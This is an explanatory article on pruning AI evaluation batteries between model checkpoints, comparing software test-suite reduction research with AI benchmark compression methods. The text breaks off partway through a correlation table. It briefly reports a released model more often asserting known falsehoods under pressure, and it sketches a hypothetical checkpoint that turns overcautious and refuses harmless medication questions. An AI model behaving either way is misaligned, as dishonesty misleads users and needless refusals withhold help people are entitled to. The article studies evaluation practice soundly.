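# Pruning AI evaluations between model updates, and whether the pruned battery misses later regressions

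## Evaluation batteries, checkpoints and two ways to run fewer tests

An AI evaluation is a set of test items and a scoring rule that a developer uses to measure one capability or safety property of a model. Each item is a single question, prompt or task. Companies that build large language models keep dozens of evaluations, and a company's battery is the full, fixed collection it could run on a model. The company runs all or part of the battery on checkpoints, which are the versions of a model it saves during training and at release. Full runs cost money and sometimes take days, so developers drop evaluations that look redundant and rerun only some of the others. The risk of doing either is that a later checkpoint gets worse at something and nobody runs the test that would have shown it.

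Software engineers economise in the same two ways when they change a program and retest it, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

### What a battery contains

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models independently of their makers, publishes a small and unusually well-documented suite called the Intelligence Index. Version 5 has nine evaluations, and the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the number of items, the number of attempts and the scoring rule for each. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 very hard exam questions. The model answers each one once, and a second language model checks the answer against a reference answer. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that the model carries out by typing commands into a terminal. The model attempts each task three times, and an attempt earns credit only if the result passes automatic tests. The smallest evaluation has 40 physics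 problems, and the largest has 3,000 factual questions. Running one model through all nine evaluations takes 6,252 attempts at 5,156 items.

Developers' own batteries are bigger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model under two levels of safeguards) in seven areas before release, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers more than thirty capability evaluations, with roughly as many again on safety and dangerous capabilities. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 came out with 40 rows of benchmark scores and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 with 43, according to Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. ("Benchmark" is the usual word for a published evaluation that many developers share.)

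### Why the same evaluations run so often, and what they cost

A release announcement includes only a small fraction of the benchmark scores collected during a model's development. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe how researchers run the same benchmarks repeatedly to track training progress, compare design choices and pick the checkpoint to release. Releases also follow one another quickly. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had replaced its GPT-6 Sol model after a week. Some outside safety testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, where they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

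The cost of a pass depends heavily on the model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its index in October, the most expensive of the ten leading models cost $13.04 per task and the cheapest $0.96. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Over the whole index, it read 28.3 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and wrote 275 million. At list prices, one pass would cost at least $15,500, even if every token it read got the 98% discount for text already in the service's memory. A pass of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September cost $3,013.30, according to the figures in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, but it used an older set of nine evaluations, so the fivefold gap reflects differences in both the models and the tests.

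Much of the expense comes from agentic evaluations, in which the model works through a task over many steps. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 for running one agent on eight such benchmarks. In *EarlyEval* (2026), a single pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software-repair tasks, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models, and a development cycle can include dozens of passes. PaperBench, which asks an agent to replicate twenty research papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 per agent, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Most of these figures cover a single attempt at each item. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on nine models and nine benchmarks, and eight attempts per item would have raised that to about $320,000.

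Testing multiple checkpoints multiplies these costs. The research group EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 small models in its Pythia suite, 2,464 in total, and Hugging Face cites an estimate by Perlitz and colleagues that evaluating every checkpoint can cost more than pretraining, the main phase of training. That holds for small models, but for a model that costs $50 million or more to train, a few thousand dollars per pass is a minor expense, and a developer running its own model does not pay list prices. At the largest companies, limited time before a release is probably a stronger reason to prune than cost.

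### What counts as a regression

A regression is a change for the worse from one checkpoint to the next. For a capability, that usually means a lower score, but whether the score falls can depend on the scoring rule. On factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Its score would rise under a rule that counts only correct answers. Anthropic used a net score, and Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Mythos 5, by a margin within the error bars.

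A model that refused every request would score perfectly on a set of harmful requests but be useless, so developers also test models with harmless requests on sensitive subjects. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It was also less honest under pressure, more often following instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the falsehood to be minor. Anthropic tests its models heavily, and this released model still had these regressions. The public knows about them because Anthropic reran the relevant evaluations.

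The comparison also needs to specify the earlier model. On an automated audit of misaligned behaviour (conduct at odds with what the developer or user intends), Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5.

For dangerous capabilities, a rise in the score is the change for the worse, so a developer who watched only for falling scores would mistake it for an improvement. Anthropic reads its chemical and biological results against two thresholds. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known weapon, and a model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 between the two, with some uncertainty. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, went further in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an estimate from the newer system card,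 based on an exercise with expert teams. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model stays below CB-2 but complains that nobody has specified what number would cross it.

### Reduction, selection and prioritisation

Regression testing, in software, means rerunning old tests after a change to check that the change has not broken what used to work. It is expensive, so engineers have long looked for ways to do less of it. *Lessons learned from replicating a study on information-retrieval based test case prioritization* (2022) cites estimates as high as 80% of all testing costs. *Test Case Prioritization Using Test Similarities* (2018) sets out the usual model, which has a program P, a modified version P′, and a suite of tests written for P. Engineers can economise on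 the suite in three ways.

Reduction, or pruning (also called test-suite minimisation in the software literature), permanently removes tests that an engineer judges redundant from their results on earlier versions. AI evaluators prune both single items and whole evaluations. The physics evaluation in the Intelligence Index began with 70 questions, but Artificial Analysis scores only 40, leaving out the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. This is sensible for ranking strong models, since questions that they all answer correctly don't help distinguish them. But a later model could fail those 30 questions without lowering its score.

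Selection means choosing which tests to run for each new version, based on what has changed. In software, engineers can often record which lines of code each test executes, then rerun the tests that execute the changed lines. The tests left out stay in the suite and may be chosen next time.

Prioritisation orders the tests from most to least valuable, and the tester works down the list until the time or money runs out. *TPSQLi* (2025), a paper on testing web applications, describes it as the safer strategy because it eliminates nothing. The suite does stay whole, but any run with a short budget still skips the tests at the bottom of the list, as if they had been removed. Those tests can move up the list for the next version.

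Researchers working on cheaper AI evaluation divide methods in similar ways, under other names. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on "benchmark compression" and first sorts methods by whether the evaluator fixes the subset of items before testing or chooses items as results come in. Some fixed subsets are based on earlier models' answers, which corresponds to reduction. Others use an easily obtained signal from the new model itself, which is closer to selection. Methods that test in stages and stop once the result is precise enough resemble prioritisation. In the survey, all these methods aim to keep the error L(θ_comp, θ_full) below some tolerance ε while keeping the cost C_comp below C_full, where θ_full is the result of the full evaluation and θ_comp is the estimate from the smaller one. This condition concerns one model's score or the ranking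 of several, and does not include a comparison with the previous checkpoint. A method can therefore satisfy it while poorly estimating the difference between two successive versions, which is the quantity that matters for regressions.

### A battery of six

A small invented case shows how reduction restricts selection. Suppose a developer's battery consists of these six evaluations, all of them real:

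| Evaluation | What it measures | Change for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | Score falls |
| AIME | Competition mathematics | Score falls |
| Harmful requests | Handling dangerous requests safely | More harmful answers |
| Benign requests | Answering harmless requests on sensitive subjects | More refusals |
| MASK | Honesty under pressure | More false assertions |
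| ExploitBench | Turning software flaws into working attacks | Score rises |

After five checkpoints, the developer looks for evaluations to drop. AIME scores have risen and fallen with SWE-bench Verified scores, which is plausible because Zeng and Papailiopoulos found the two strongly correlated across public models. Every checkpoint has scored close to perfect on benign requests. AIME and the benign-request evaluation look redundant on this evidence, so the developer prunes both.

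Before the sixth checkpoint, the training team adds examples of firm refusals, because the fifth had answered too many harmful requests. The developer has money for two evaluations. Anyone who knows what changed would want to test harmful requests, to see whether the repair worked, and benign requests, to see whether the model has become overcautious. That pair is one of fifteen possible in the original battery, but pruning removed the benign-request evaluation, so none of the six remaining pairs includes it. The developer tests harmful requests and runs MASK, finds that the harmful-request score has improved and the MASK score has held steady, and releases a model that now refuses to answer people who ask about the side effects of their medication.

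Let B be the full battery, R the tests that remain after reduction, and S the tests selected for a given checkpoint. Because S ⊆ R ⊆ B, no selection rule can find a regression that shows up only in tests outside R, so the selection rule was not at fault here. If the developer had ranked all six and run the top two, benign requests would have ranked near the bottom through five uneventful checkpoints, but the developer could still have promoted it for the sixth.

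None of this proves that pruning does harm in practice. Removing AIME did the developer no harm in this example, and the savings could go toward repeated runs of the remaining four evaluations, which would make their scores more reliable. The harm depends on how often a regression appears only in a removed test. *On the Interaction between Test-Suite Reduction and Regression-Test Selection Strategies* (Ruland and Lochau, 2022) found that, for small C programs, removing redundant tests almost always made later test selection worse at finding bugs. The question for AI developers is whether pruning a battery based on results from past checkpoints also makes the tests they select for future checkpoints worse at finding regressions, and by how much.

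An answer from software testing doesn't carry over directly to AI models. An update can alter billions of a model's numerical weights at once, and there is no record of which evaluations depend on which weights, so a developer can't list the affected evaluations the way a programmer can list the tests that touch changed lines of code.

Evaluation results also vary more between runs than software test results do. A typical software test feeds fixed inputs to code that carries out the same steps every time, so it gives the same result until something changes, although tests that depend on timing or a network can vary. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token and normally draws one at random. One different draw early in an answer can change everything after it, and in an agent task it can change which files the model opens and which commands it runs. Turning off the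 random draw doesn't remove all the variation, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. If another language model does the grading, the grade may vary too. Zeng and Papailiopoulos put the variation at 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts, and at more than 5 points when the evaluator changes the harness, the software that presents the items and collects the answers. A two-point fall from one checkpoint to the next may therefore be a regression or only run-to-run variation, and telling which takes repeated runs and some statistics.

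## What software testing found when reduction and selection were combined

Software engineers have mostly studied reduction and selection separately. Sebastian Ruland and Malte Lochau studied them together in *On the Interaction between Test-Suite Reduction and Regression-Test Selection Strategies*. The paper starts with a small C function for which a test is redundant in one version but needed in the next.

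### A test that stops being redundant

The function find_last takes an array and a value y, and should return the position of the last cell that equals y. Cell 0 holds the array's length n, so the search should run from cell 1 to cell n − 1. The function should return −2 if y isn't there and −1 if the array is empty.

The original version, P0, has three bugs. It starts searching at cell 0 (bug 1), stops one cell early (bug 2), and accepts any value less than or equal to y (bug 3). The developer fixes them one at a time, producing versions P1, P2 and P3. Test t1 uses an empty array. Test t2 searches for 4 in the array [4, 5, 5, 3], and test t6 searches for 0 in [4, 0, 1, 0].

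| Version | Cells searched | What counts as a match | t2 (correct answer −2) | t6 (correct answer 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 0 to 2 | ≤ y | 0, wrong | 1, wrong |
| P1 | 1 to 2 | ≤ y | −2, correct | 1, wrong |
| P2 | 1 to 3 | ≤ y | 3, wrong | 3, correct |
| P3 | 1 to 3 | = y | −2, correct | 3, correct |

(Ruland and Lochau print 3 in the first cell of both arrays, but the results they describe follow only if that cell holds 4.)

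The developer starts with tests t1 and t2 and wants them to exercise every branch, meaning each of the two ways a conditional can go. The function has three conditionals (the check for an empty array, the loop, and the comparison with y), so it has six branches. The two tests cover all six on P0. Test t2 fails, and the developer fixes bug 1.

On P1, t2 no longer produces a match, so no test covers the branch for a successful comparison. The developer adds t6 to cover it. Because t6 also covers every other branch that t2 covers, t2 is now redundant, and the developer removes it. Test t6 then fails because of bug 2, which the developer also fixes.

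Tests t1 and t6 now pass on P2 and still cover all six branches, but bug 3 remains. Test t2 would have exposed it, because P2 returns position 3 for a value that isn't in the array. The coverage figures don't reveal the missed bug. Recalculating redundancy on P2 wouldn't reliably help either, because t2 and t6 cover the same five branches there, so a coverage-based method could keep either one.

### Redundancy as a set-cover problem

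Most research on reduction defines redundancy by coverage, as in this example. Each branch (or line, or function) is a goal, each test covers some set of goals, and the reduced suite must cover every goal that the full suite covers. Finding the smallest such suite is the minimum set-cover problem. Let xᵢ be 1 if the tester keeps test tᵢ and 0 otherwise. The task is to minimise Σxᵢ such that, for each goal, the xᵢ of the tests that cover it add up to at least 1. For P1 the constraints simplify to x₁ ≥ 1 (only t1 covers the empty-array branch), x₆ ≥ 1 (only t6 covers the successful comparison) and x₂ + x₆ ≥ 1 for the rest. The smallest suite that meets these constraints contains t1 and t6.

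Set cover is NP-hard, so an exact solution can take impractically long for a large suite. Ruland and Lochau compared three ways of solving it:

- The exact method gives the constraints to an integer-programming solver, which returns a smallest possible suite.
- The greedy method keeps picking the test that covers the most goals still uncovered. It is fast but can overshoot. If test A covers goals 1 to 3, test B covers goals 4 to 6 and test C covers goals 2 to 5, it picks C and then needs both A and B, when A and B alone would have done.
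- The similarity-based method, FAST++, describes each test by how often each input value occurs in it. It starts from a random test, favours tests unlike those it already has, and stops once it has covered every goal. It tends to leave the largest suites of the three.

A larger suite can catch bugs in later versions that a smaller one would miss. If FAST++ happened to start with t2 on P1, it would still need t1 and t6, so it would keep all three, including t2, which exposes bug 3 on P2. The exact method would always drop t2. All three methods rely on a coverage record from one version of the program, which contains no information about what the developer will change next.

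### Reaching a change and revealing it

Selection does use the change. A modification-traversing test executes the changed code. A modification-revealing test also produces a different output after the change. Between P2 and P3, the developer changes only the comparison with y. Tests t2 and t6 both execute that line, so both traverse the modification. Only t2 reveals it, because its output changes from 3 to −2, while t6 returns 3 in both versions. Test t1 never reaches the comparison, so it does not traverse the modification.

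A tester who has a record of which lines each test executes can find traversing tests fairly easily. Revealing tests are much harder to find, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether one exists, because that would mean deciding whether two programs always behave alike. Ruland and Lochau built a small comparison program that runs the old and new versions on the same input, and used a tool called a model checker to search for an input on which the outputs differ.

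"Selection" in their study therefore includes generating new tests as well as picking from existing ones. At each version, they generated tests aimed at the latest changes and added them to the older tests.

### Testing 144 strategies

The experiment used 13 program units, each a C function and the functions it calls. Six came from betaflight (software for flight controllers), six from netdata (a monitoring tool) and one from wrk (a tool for measuring web-server performance). The units ranged from 270 to 950 lines and had between 4 and 18 revisions each. Good records of real bugs were hard to find, so Ruland and Lochau created bugs with a mutation tool, which automatically alters a line of code. A suite caught the bug if at least one of its tests gave different outputs on the correct and faulty copies of a revision. A strategy's detection rate is the share of revisions in which its suite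 caught the bug.

They varied five settings: the type of test (traversing or revealing), the number of new tests for each change (one to three), the number of previous versions used for comparison (one to three), the reduction method (none or one of the three above), and what to carry forward from the previous version (its full suite, its reduced suite or nothing). Leaving out combinations that make no sense, such as carrying forward a reduced suite without reducing, gives 144 strategies, of which 108 include reduction.

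| Strategy | New tests | Reduction | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best (tied) | Revealing | None, or similarity-based | 0.3659 |
| Baseline that keeps older tests | Traversing | None | 0.306 |
| Baseline that discards older tests | Traversing | None | 0.224 |
| Worst | Traversing | Similarity-based | 0.119 |

The type of test mattered most. Almost every strategy with revealing tests beat the best strategy with traversing tests, but revealing tests took longer to generate. Test generation took about 6 seconds of processor time for the fastest traversing strategy and 993 seconds for the slowest revealing one. Even the best strategies missed nearly two thirds of the bugs.

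Reduction almost always lowered the detection rate, but two of the four strategies that Ruland and Lochau list as tied for best used a reduction method, FAST++. (Their list has five entries because one strategy appears twice.) Both FAST++ strategies generated the maximum number of revealing tests, and FAST++ probably left enough of them in place because it removes less than the other methods. The worst strategy also used FAST++, but with traversing tests.

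This result is weaker evidence about *earlier* pruning than it might seem, because in every strategy with reduction, Ruland and Lochau added the new tests, reduced the combined suite, and only then measured what it caught. Reduction could therefore remove a test that would have caught the bug in the version being tested. They also compared carrying forward the full suite with carrying forward the reduced one, and found almost no difference, except that revealing tests combined with exact reduction did significantly worse with the reduced suite. But both cases ended with another round of reduction, which would hide much of the benefit of keeping the full suite.

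The two baselines give a cleaner comparison. Both generate one traversing test per change and neither applies reduction, but one keeps the tests from previous versions and the other discards them all. Discarding them lowers the detection rate from 0.306 to 0.224, a loss of about a quarter. The older tests clearly helped with detection, although nobody would prune that drastically.

The largest suites averaged 115.44 tests and the smallest 0.225, so more than three quarters of the smallest suites must have been empty and couldn't have caught anything. Ruland and Lochau didn't compare their reduced suites with random suites of equal size, so their results can't show whether the reduced suites missed bugs because the tests were badly chosen or because there were too few of them.

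Shi, Gyori and colleagues at the University of Illinois had already made that comparison for reduction alone in *Balancing Trade-Offs in Test-Suite Reduction* (2014). In 18 open-source Java projects, they counted how many mutants (small artificial bugs inserted by a tool) the reduced suites no longer caught. Greedy reduction by statement coverage removed a median of 62.9% of the tests and lost a median of 3.5% of the mutants that the full suite had caught. Random suites of the same size lost 27.5%. By this measure, coverage is a good guide to which tests a developer can remove, and much of what Ruland and Lochau observed may be due to running very few tests.

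A developer can also use mutants directly to reduce a test suite, keeping enough tests to catch every mutant that the full suite catches. In the same projects, this removed a median of 51.0% of the tests, about 12 percentage points less than reduction that didn't require catching all those mutants.

### Reducing once and selecting afterwards

In 2015 the Illinois group ran an experiment closer to what a developer would do. In *Comparing and Combining Test-Suite Reduction and Regression Test Selection*, Shi, Yung and colleagues took 17 Java projects, reduced each one's test suite at one point in its history, and followed the reduced suite through later commits (the recorded changes to the code), 4,793 in all. As each project changed, they added the tests its developers had written and dropped the ones its developers had deleted.

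The selection tool was Ekstazi, which records the files that each test depends on and reruns a test if any of those files changes. Selection is called safe if it leaves out only tests whose results the change cannot affect. Let O be the full suite at some commit, S the tests selected from O, and E the reduced suite as it stands at that commit. A developer who combines the two methods runs S ∩ E. With safe selection, S contains every test whose result the change could affect, so the combination can miss something only because reduction had already removed a test in S.

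A mutant in a distant part of the program may have nothing to do with the latest change, so Shi and colleagues counted a mutant as change-related if at least one selected test caught it and no unselected test did. They measured the loss as the share of these mutants that the reduced suite missed. The median loss was as high as 5.93% in one project, and individual measurements reached 9.68% in another, LA4J.

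Reducing the suite and then selecting from it also saved little, running only 5.34 percentage points less of the full suite than selection alone. Selection alone ran an average of 40.15 points less than reduction alone, or 22.61 points less excluding commits for which it selected no tests. Shi and colleagues concluded that a developer who wants only one of the methods should choose selection. Its main drawback is that the number of selected tests varies widely between commits, which makes the amount of testing hard to predict.

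Pruning weakened later selection, typically by at most a few percent of the relevant mutants, and it saved little additional testing because selection alone already provided most of the savings. Selection can only provide those savings with a tool that identifies which tests a change might affect.

### Real failures instead of artificial ones

The loss looked much larger when researchers used real failures instead of artificial bugs. Shi, Gyori and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Test-Suite Reduction in Real Software Evolution*, collected 1,478 failed builds from the 27,461 that 32 Java projects had run. A build is an automatic run that compiles and tests the latest code. The researchers reduced each project's test suite at one or more earlier points (321 in total) and checked which later failures the reduced suite would have caught.

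They called their measure failed-build detection loss. If F is the set of failed builds after the reduction, and F_r is the subset in which the reduced suite still finds every fault that the full suite found, then the loss is

100 × (|F| − |F_r|) / |F|.

Missed faults are hard to count because one fault can make several tests fail. A web framework called vraptor4 had 753 tests at the point of reduction, and greedy reduction by coverage kept 334. In one later build, the only test that failed was one that reduction would have removed, so the build would have passed. In another build, nine tests failed, and reduction would have kept one of them. The researchers found that all nine failures came from the same mistake, which the developers had fixed by changing one line, so the one remaining test would have been enough to detect it.

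Nobody can investigate every build by hand like this, so Shi and colleagues calculated the loss under several assumptions. The most optimistic is that all the failures in a build share one fault, so a single surviving failure is enough to find it. The most pessimistic is that every failing test has its own fault, so removing any of them counts as a miss. Two intermediate versions group the failures by where the tests sit in the code. The averages across projects for greedy reduction were:

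| Basis for reduction | Loss if each build has one fault | Loss if each failing test has its own fault |
|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 26.1% | 52.2% |
| Mutants caught | 13.1% | 36.2% |

These figures exclude builds in which only tests written after the reduction failed. Across all methods and ways of counting, the average loss ranged from 9.5% to 52.2%. The upper figure probably overestimates missed faults, since one mistake often breaks several tests. Counting all failed builds, the loss for vraptor4 was 1.4% under the optimistic assumption and 50.5% under the pessimistic one. Even under the optimistic assumption, greedy reduction by coverage would have missed about a quarter of the failed builds.

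A developer could accept such a loss if it were predictable, but it mostly wasn't. The usual check counts the mutants that the reduced suite misses on the day of the reduction. The share missed averaged only 2.7%, and it explained at most a quarter of the variation in later detection loss (R² = 0.25, where 1 would be perfect prediction). The size of the reduced suite was a somewhat better predictor (R² = 0.45). The best predictor was the loss that the same reduced suite would have caused on earlier failed builds, which a developer can calculate from old records. Its R² was 0.57, below the 0.7 that Shi and colleagues required for a strong relationship.

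The loss also didn't reliably grow with time. Of the 28 projects with enough failures to show a trend, it rose in 11, fell in 9 and stayed flat in 8, so developers can't solve the problem just by restoring the full suite after a set number of builds.

Many tests never failed, and a developer with perfect foresight could have kept only about 20% of the suite on average without missing anything. But coverage didn't correctly identify which tests could be dropped.

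### Studies that found little loss

*An Empirical Study of JUnit Test-Suite Reduction* (2011) reached a more favorable conclusion about reduction. Zhang, Marinov and colleagues applied four reduction methods to the test suites developed alongside 19 versions of four Java programs, varying the kind of coverage and whether to remove single tests or whole groups. Depending on the combination, the suites shrank by an average of 12.46% to 65.52%, but lost the ability to detect an average of only 1.47% to 5.33% of mutants and 0% to 12.96% of bugs planted by hand. For seven of the 19 versions, no combination reduced the number of mutants detected.

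An earlier study of C programs by Rothermel and colleagues found losses above 50%, and in some cases 100%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes partly from the programs and the tests. The C programs had only 138 to 516 lines, and each had hundreds or thousands of tests, many of them generated automatically. This seems a fair explanation for the gap between those two studies, but it doesn't explain why the 2018 study found so much more loss than Zhang's, since both used ordinary Java projects with their own tests.

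One difference is that Zhang and colleagues planted their bugs in the same version on which they had reduced the suite. Their experiment therefore can't show the value of a test like t2, which is useless on P1 but valuable on P2. There is little evidence that this difference matters, although it would be expected to matter a good deal. In 2014, Shi and colleagues followed reduced suites through later versions and found that the median loss in mutants grew by at most 0.76 percentage points. In 2018, they found no steady rise in loss with distance from the reduction.

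The kind of bug probably matters more. A mutation tool scatters small changes through a program, and many of them would make several tests fail. Real failures often involve fewer tests. In 19 of the 32 projects from 2018, the average failed build had fewer than five failing tests, and a method that discards half the suite can easily discard all of them. Some of those failures may not have come from faults. *Improving Regression Testing Efficiency and Reliability via Test-Suite Transformations* (Shi, 2020) cites an estimate that flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code, caused 13% of failed builds in one set of open-source projects. That is too few to explain the whole gap. For a developer worried about future regressions, the real failures deserve more weight than the mutants, even though the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

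### What these results take for granted

All these experiments need tests that always give the same result on the same code. Ruland and Lochau included only functions that always return the same output for the same input, and they assumed that only the code differed between runs. A single changed output could therefore show that a modification had an effect.

Selection also needs a record of what changed. Ruland and Lochau labelled every modified line, and Ekstazi checks which files have changed. Without such a record, a tester can't identify modification-traversing tests or be sure that selection is safe.

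Finally, testing requires what software engineers call an oracle, someone or something that decides whether an output is right. In the C experiment, the oracle was the correct copy of each revision. In the Java projects, each test contained its own check and either passed or failed, whereas a benchmark score that falls from 71 to 69 is neither a pass nor a fail.

Without a record of what changed, selection is no longer guaranteed to miss nothing. Reduction can still do harm without that record, because it can remove one of two tests that overlapped in the past but react differently to a later change. An AI developer, who lacks such a record, therefore still risks missing regressions after pruning but can't use the kind of selection that worked so well in the Java projects.

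The size of that loss is harder to estimate for AI evaluations, because branch coverage isn't a useful measure of redundancy for them. Nearly every prompt runs the same code inside a language model, so by that measure a single evaluation would make almost all the others redundant. AI evaluators have to judge redundancy from the scores instead.

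## How an AI evaluation is judged redundant

AI evaluators judge redundancy by prediction instead of code coverage. They call an evaluation redundant if they could have predicted past models' scores on it from those models' scores on other evaluations.

Under this definition, an evaluation's content does not affect whether it is redundant. A maths contest and a set of coding tasks share no questions, but if strong models do well on both and weak models do badly on both, either set of scores predicts the other. The verdict depends on which models the evaluator has tested, so it can change when the evaluator adds new ones, even if the questions stay the same.

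The evidence comes from a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per evaluation. To prune items within an evaluation, the evaluator needs a larger table with one column per item, in which each cell is usually 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect). In their survey, Ling and colleagues sort the 119 papers into seven groups:

| Group | Papers | How the evaluator saves work |
|---|---|---|
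| Content-based | 10 | Samples at random, or chooses items by their text or topic |
| Historical-response | 26 | Chooses items using earlier models' answers |
| Target-conditioned | 15 | Chooses items using a cheap first look at the new model |
| Cross-benchmark | 14 | Reduces several evaluations together |
| Adaptive item selection | 21 | Chooses each item after seeing the previous answers |
| Sequential stopping | 15 | Stops once the result is clear enough |
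| Analysis | 18 | Studies redundancy and reliability without necessarily saving anything |

Historical-response and cross-benchmark methods are the closest to pruning.

### Pruning items within an evaluation

The simplest way to shorten an evaluation is to draw items at random. If a model answers a share p of the n sampled items correctly, and the full evaluation has N items, the standard error of the estimate is

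√[ p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) ].

If a model gets 70% of a random sample of 100 items right, drawn from 1,000, the standard error is about 4.3 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall within 8.5 points of the full score. With 400 items, the standard error drops to about 1.8 points. Random sampling doesn't assume that any item is redundant or use past results, so it works just as well on a model unlike any before it.

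Clustering is meant to do better with the same number of items. Anchor Points, a 2024 method covered in the survey, groups items by how confident earlier models were on each one. It keeps the most central item in each group and weights it by the group's size. Suppose ten items fall into groups of five, three and two. If a new model gets only the item from the group of three wrong, its estimated score is (5 + 2)/10, or 70%.

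This estimate is correct only if the new model passes or fails the items in each group together, as earlier models did. If the updated model fails the four unused items in the group of five but passes the one that represents them, the true score falls to 30%, but the estimate stays at 70%.

Even so, according to Ling and colleagues, fewer than 20% of the items in GSM8K (school maths problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) are enough to give results close to those from the full benchmarks.

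### Item response theory

Many of the more elaborate methods use item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and on fixed properties of the item. The version that Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, apply to language models has two parameters per item:

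P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. If a = 2, a model one unit stronger succeeds 88% of the time and a model one unit weaker 12% of the time. If a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item is much less useful for telling which model is stronger.

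The standard measure of how much an item reveals is its Fisher information:

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

For a model with θ = b, the item with a = 2 has an information value of 1, sixteen times that of the item with a = 0.5. But for a model three units stronger, the first item's value drops to about 0.01, because the model will almost certainly get it right. An item that is valuable for measuring one generation of models can therefore be nearly useless for the next.

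An evaluator can use these values to build a short fixed test or to choose items one at a time. The second method, computerised adaptive testing, starts with a rough estimate of θ, gives the model the most informative item at that level, updates the estimate and repeats. Models that answered different items can still be compared because every item is on the same scale.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried both on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items, using answers from up to 192 models. They estimated the item parameters from three quarters of the models and tested the shortened benchmarks on the rest, over 20 random splits. The chosen items estimated full scores more accurately than random sets of the same size. For several benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items were enough, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%.

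Before fitting, they removed items on which every model got the same result. This carries the same risk as Artificial Analysis's decision to leave out its 30 solved physics questions.

The parameters are also hard to estimate from so few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves, found the 25 most discriminating items in one half and re-estimated them in the other. They did this for two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. With a standard fit, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Even with nearly 200 models, some items look unusually informative only by chance, and a developer with a dozen checkpoints would find it much harder to tell which.

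Ling and colleagues warn that methods for choosing items based on past answers may lose their advantage when a new model is much stronger than the earlier ones, and that random sampling can then be competitive. These methods are therefore hardest to justify after the largest changes to a model.

### Correlation between evaluations

An evaluator can start judging whether a whole evaluation is redundant by calculating its correlation with each of the others. The correlation r is 1 if two evaluations' scores rise and fall together in a perfect straight line, and 0 if they have no straight-line relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in one evaluation's scores that a straight-line prediction from the other's accounts for.

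By this standard, most public benchmarks look redundant. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the best single predictor of each of 133 benchmarks, but one benchmark had too few models in common with any other. For 127 of the remaining 132, the best predictor had a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, and the median was 0.97.

Many of these correlations rest on very few models, though. GDPval, which covers professional work, and WideSearch, which tests search agents, have a correlation of 0.99, but only five models had scores on both, all among the strongest available. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that this doesn't mean one skill predicts the other. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks have about a 5% chance of a correlation stronger than 0.88. An evaluator who checks a hundred such pairs will nearly always find at least one correlation that strong.

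Predicting a model's score on each evaluation from its scores on all the others together is a stricter check, as long as the evaluator tests the prediction on a model left out of the fit. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) did this for 12 benchmarks of skills robots need, and found that some were much easier to predict than others. According to the paper, a benchmark can be hard to predict because it measures something distinct or because its scores are noisy. If chance accounts for half the variation in an evaluation's scores, no predictor can be expected to explain more than the other half. A developer who keeps the evaluations that are hardest to predict may therefore keep some of the least reliable ones.

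### Choosing which evaluations to keep

Two evaluations may each make the other redundant, so a developer can't drop every evaluation that has a good predictor. The problem resembles set cover, except that each dropped evaluation needs a good proxy among those that remain.

Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, recommends an objective called facility location. For a chosen set A, it adds up, over every evaluation j in the battery, that evaluation's correlation with its best proxy in A:

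F(A) = Σⱼ max r(i, j), with the maximum taken over i in A.

Negative correlations count as zero, and an evaluation in A counts as its own perfect proxy. Suppose a battery contains two maths evaluations, a coding evaluation and a refusal evaluation, with these correlations:

| | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Coding | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
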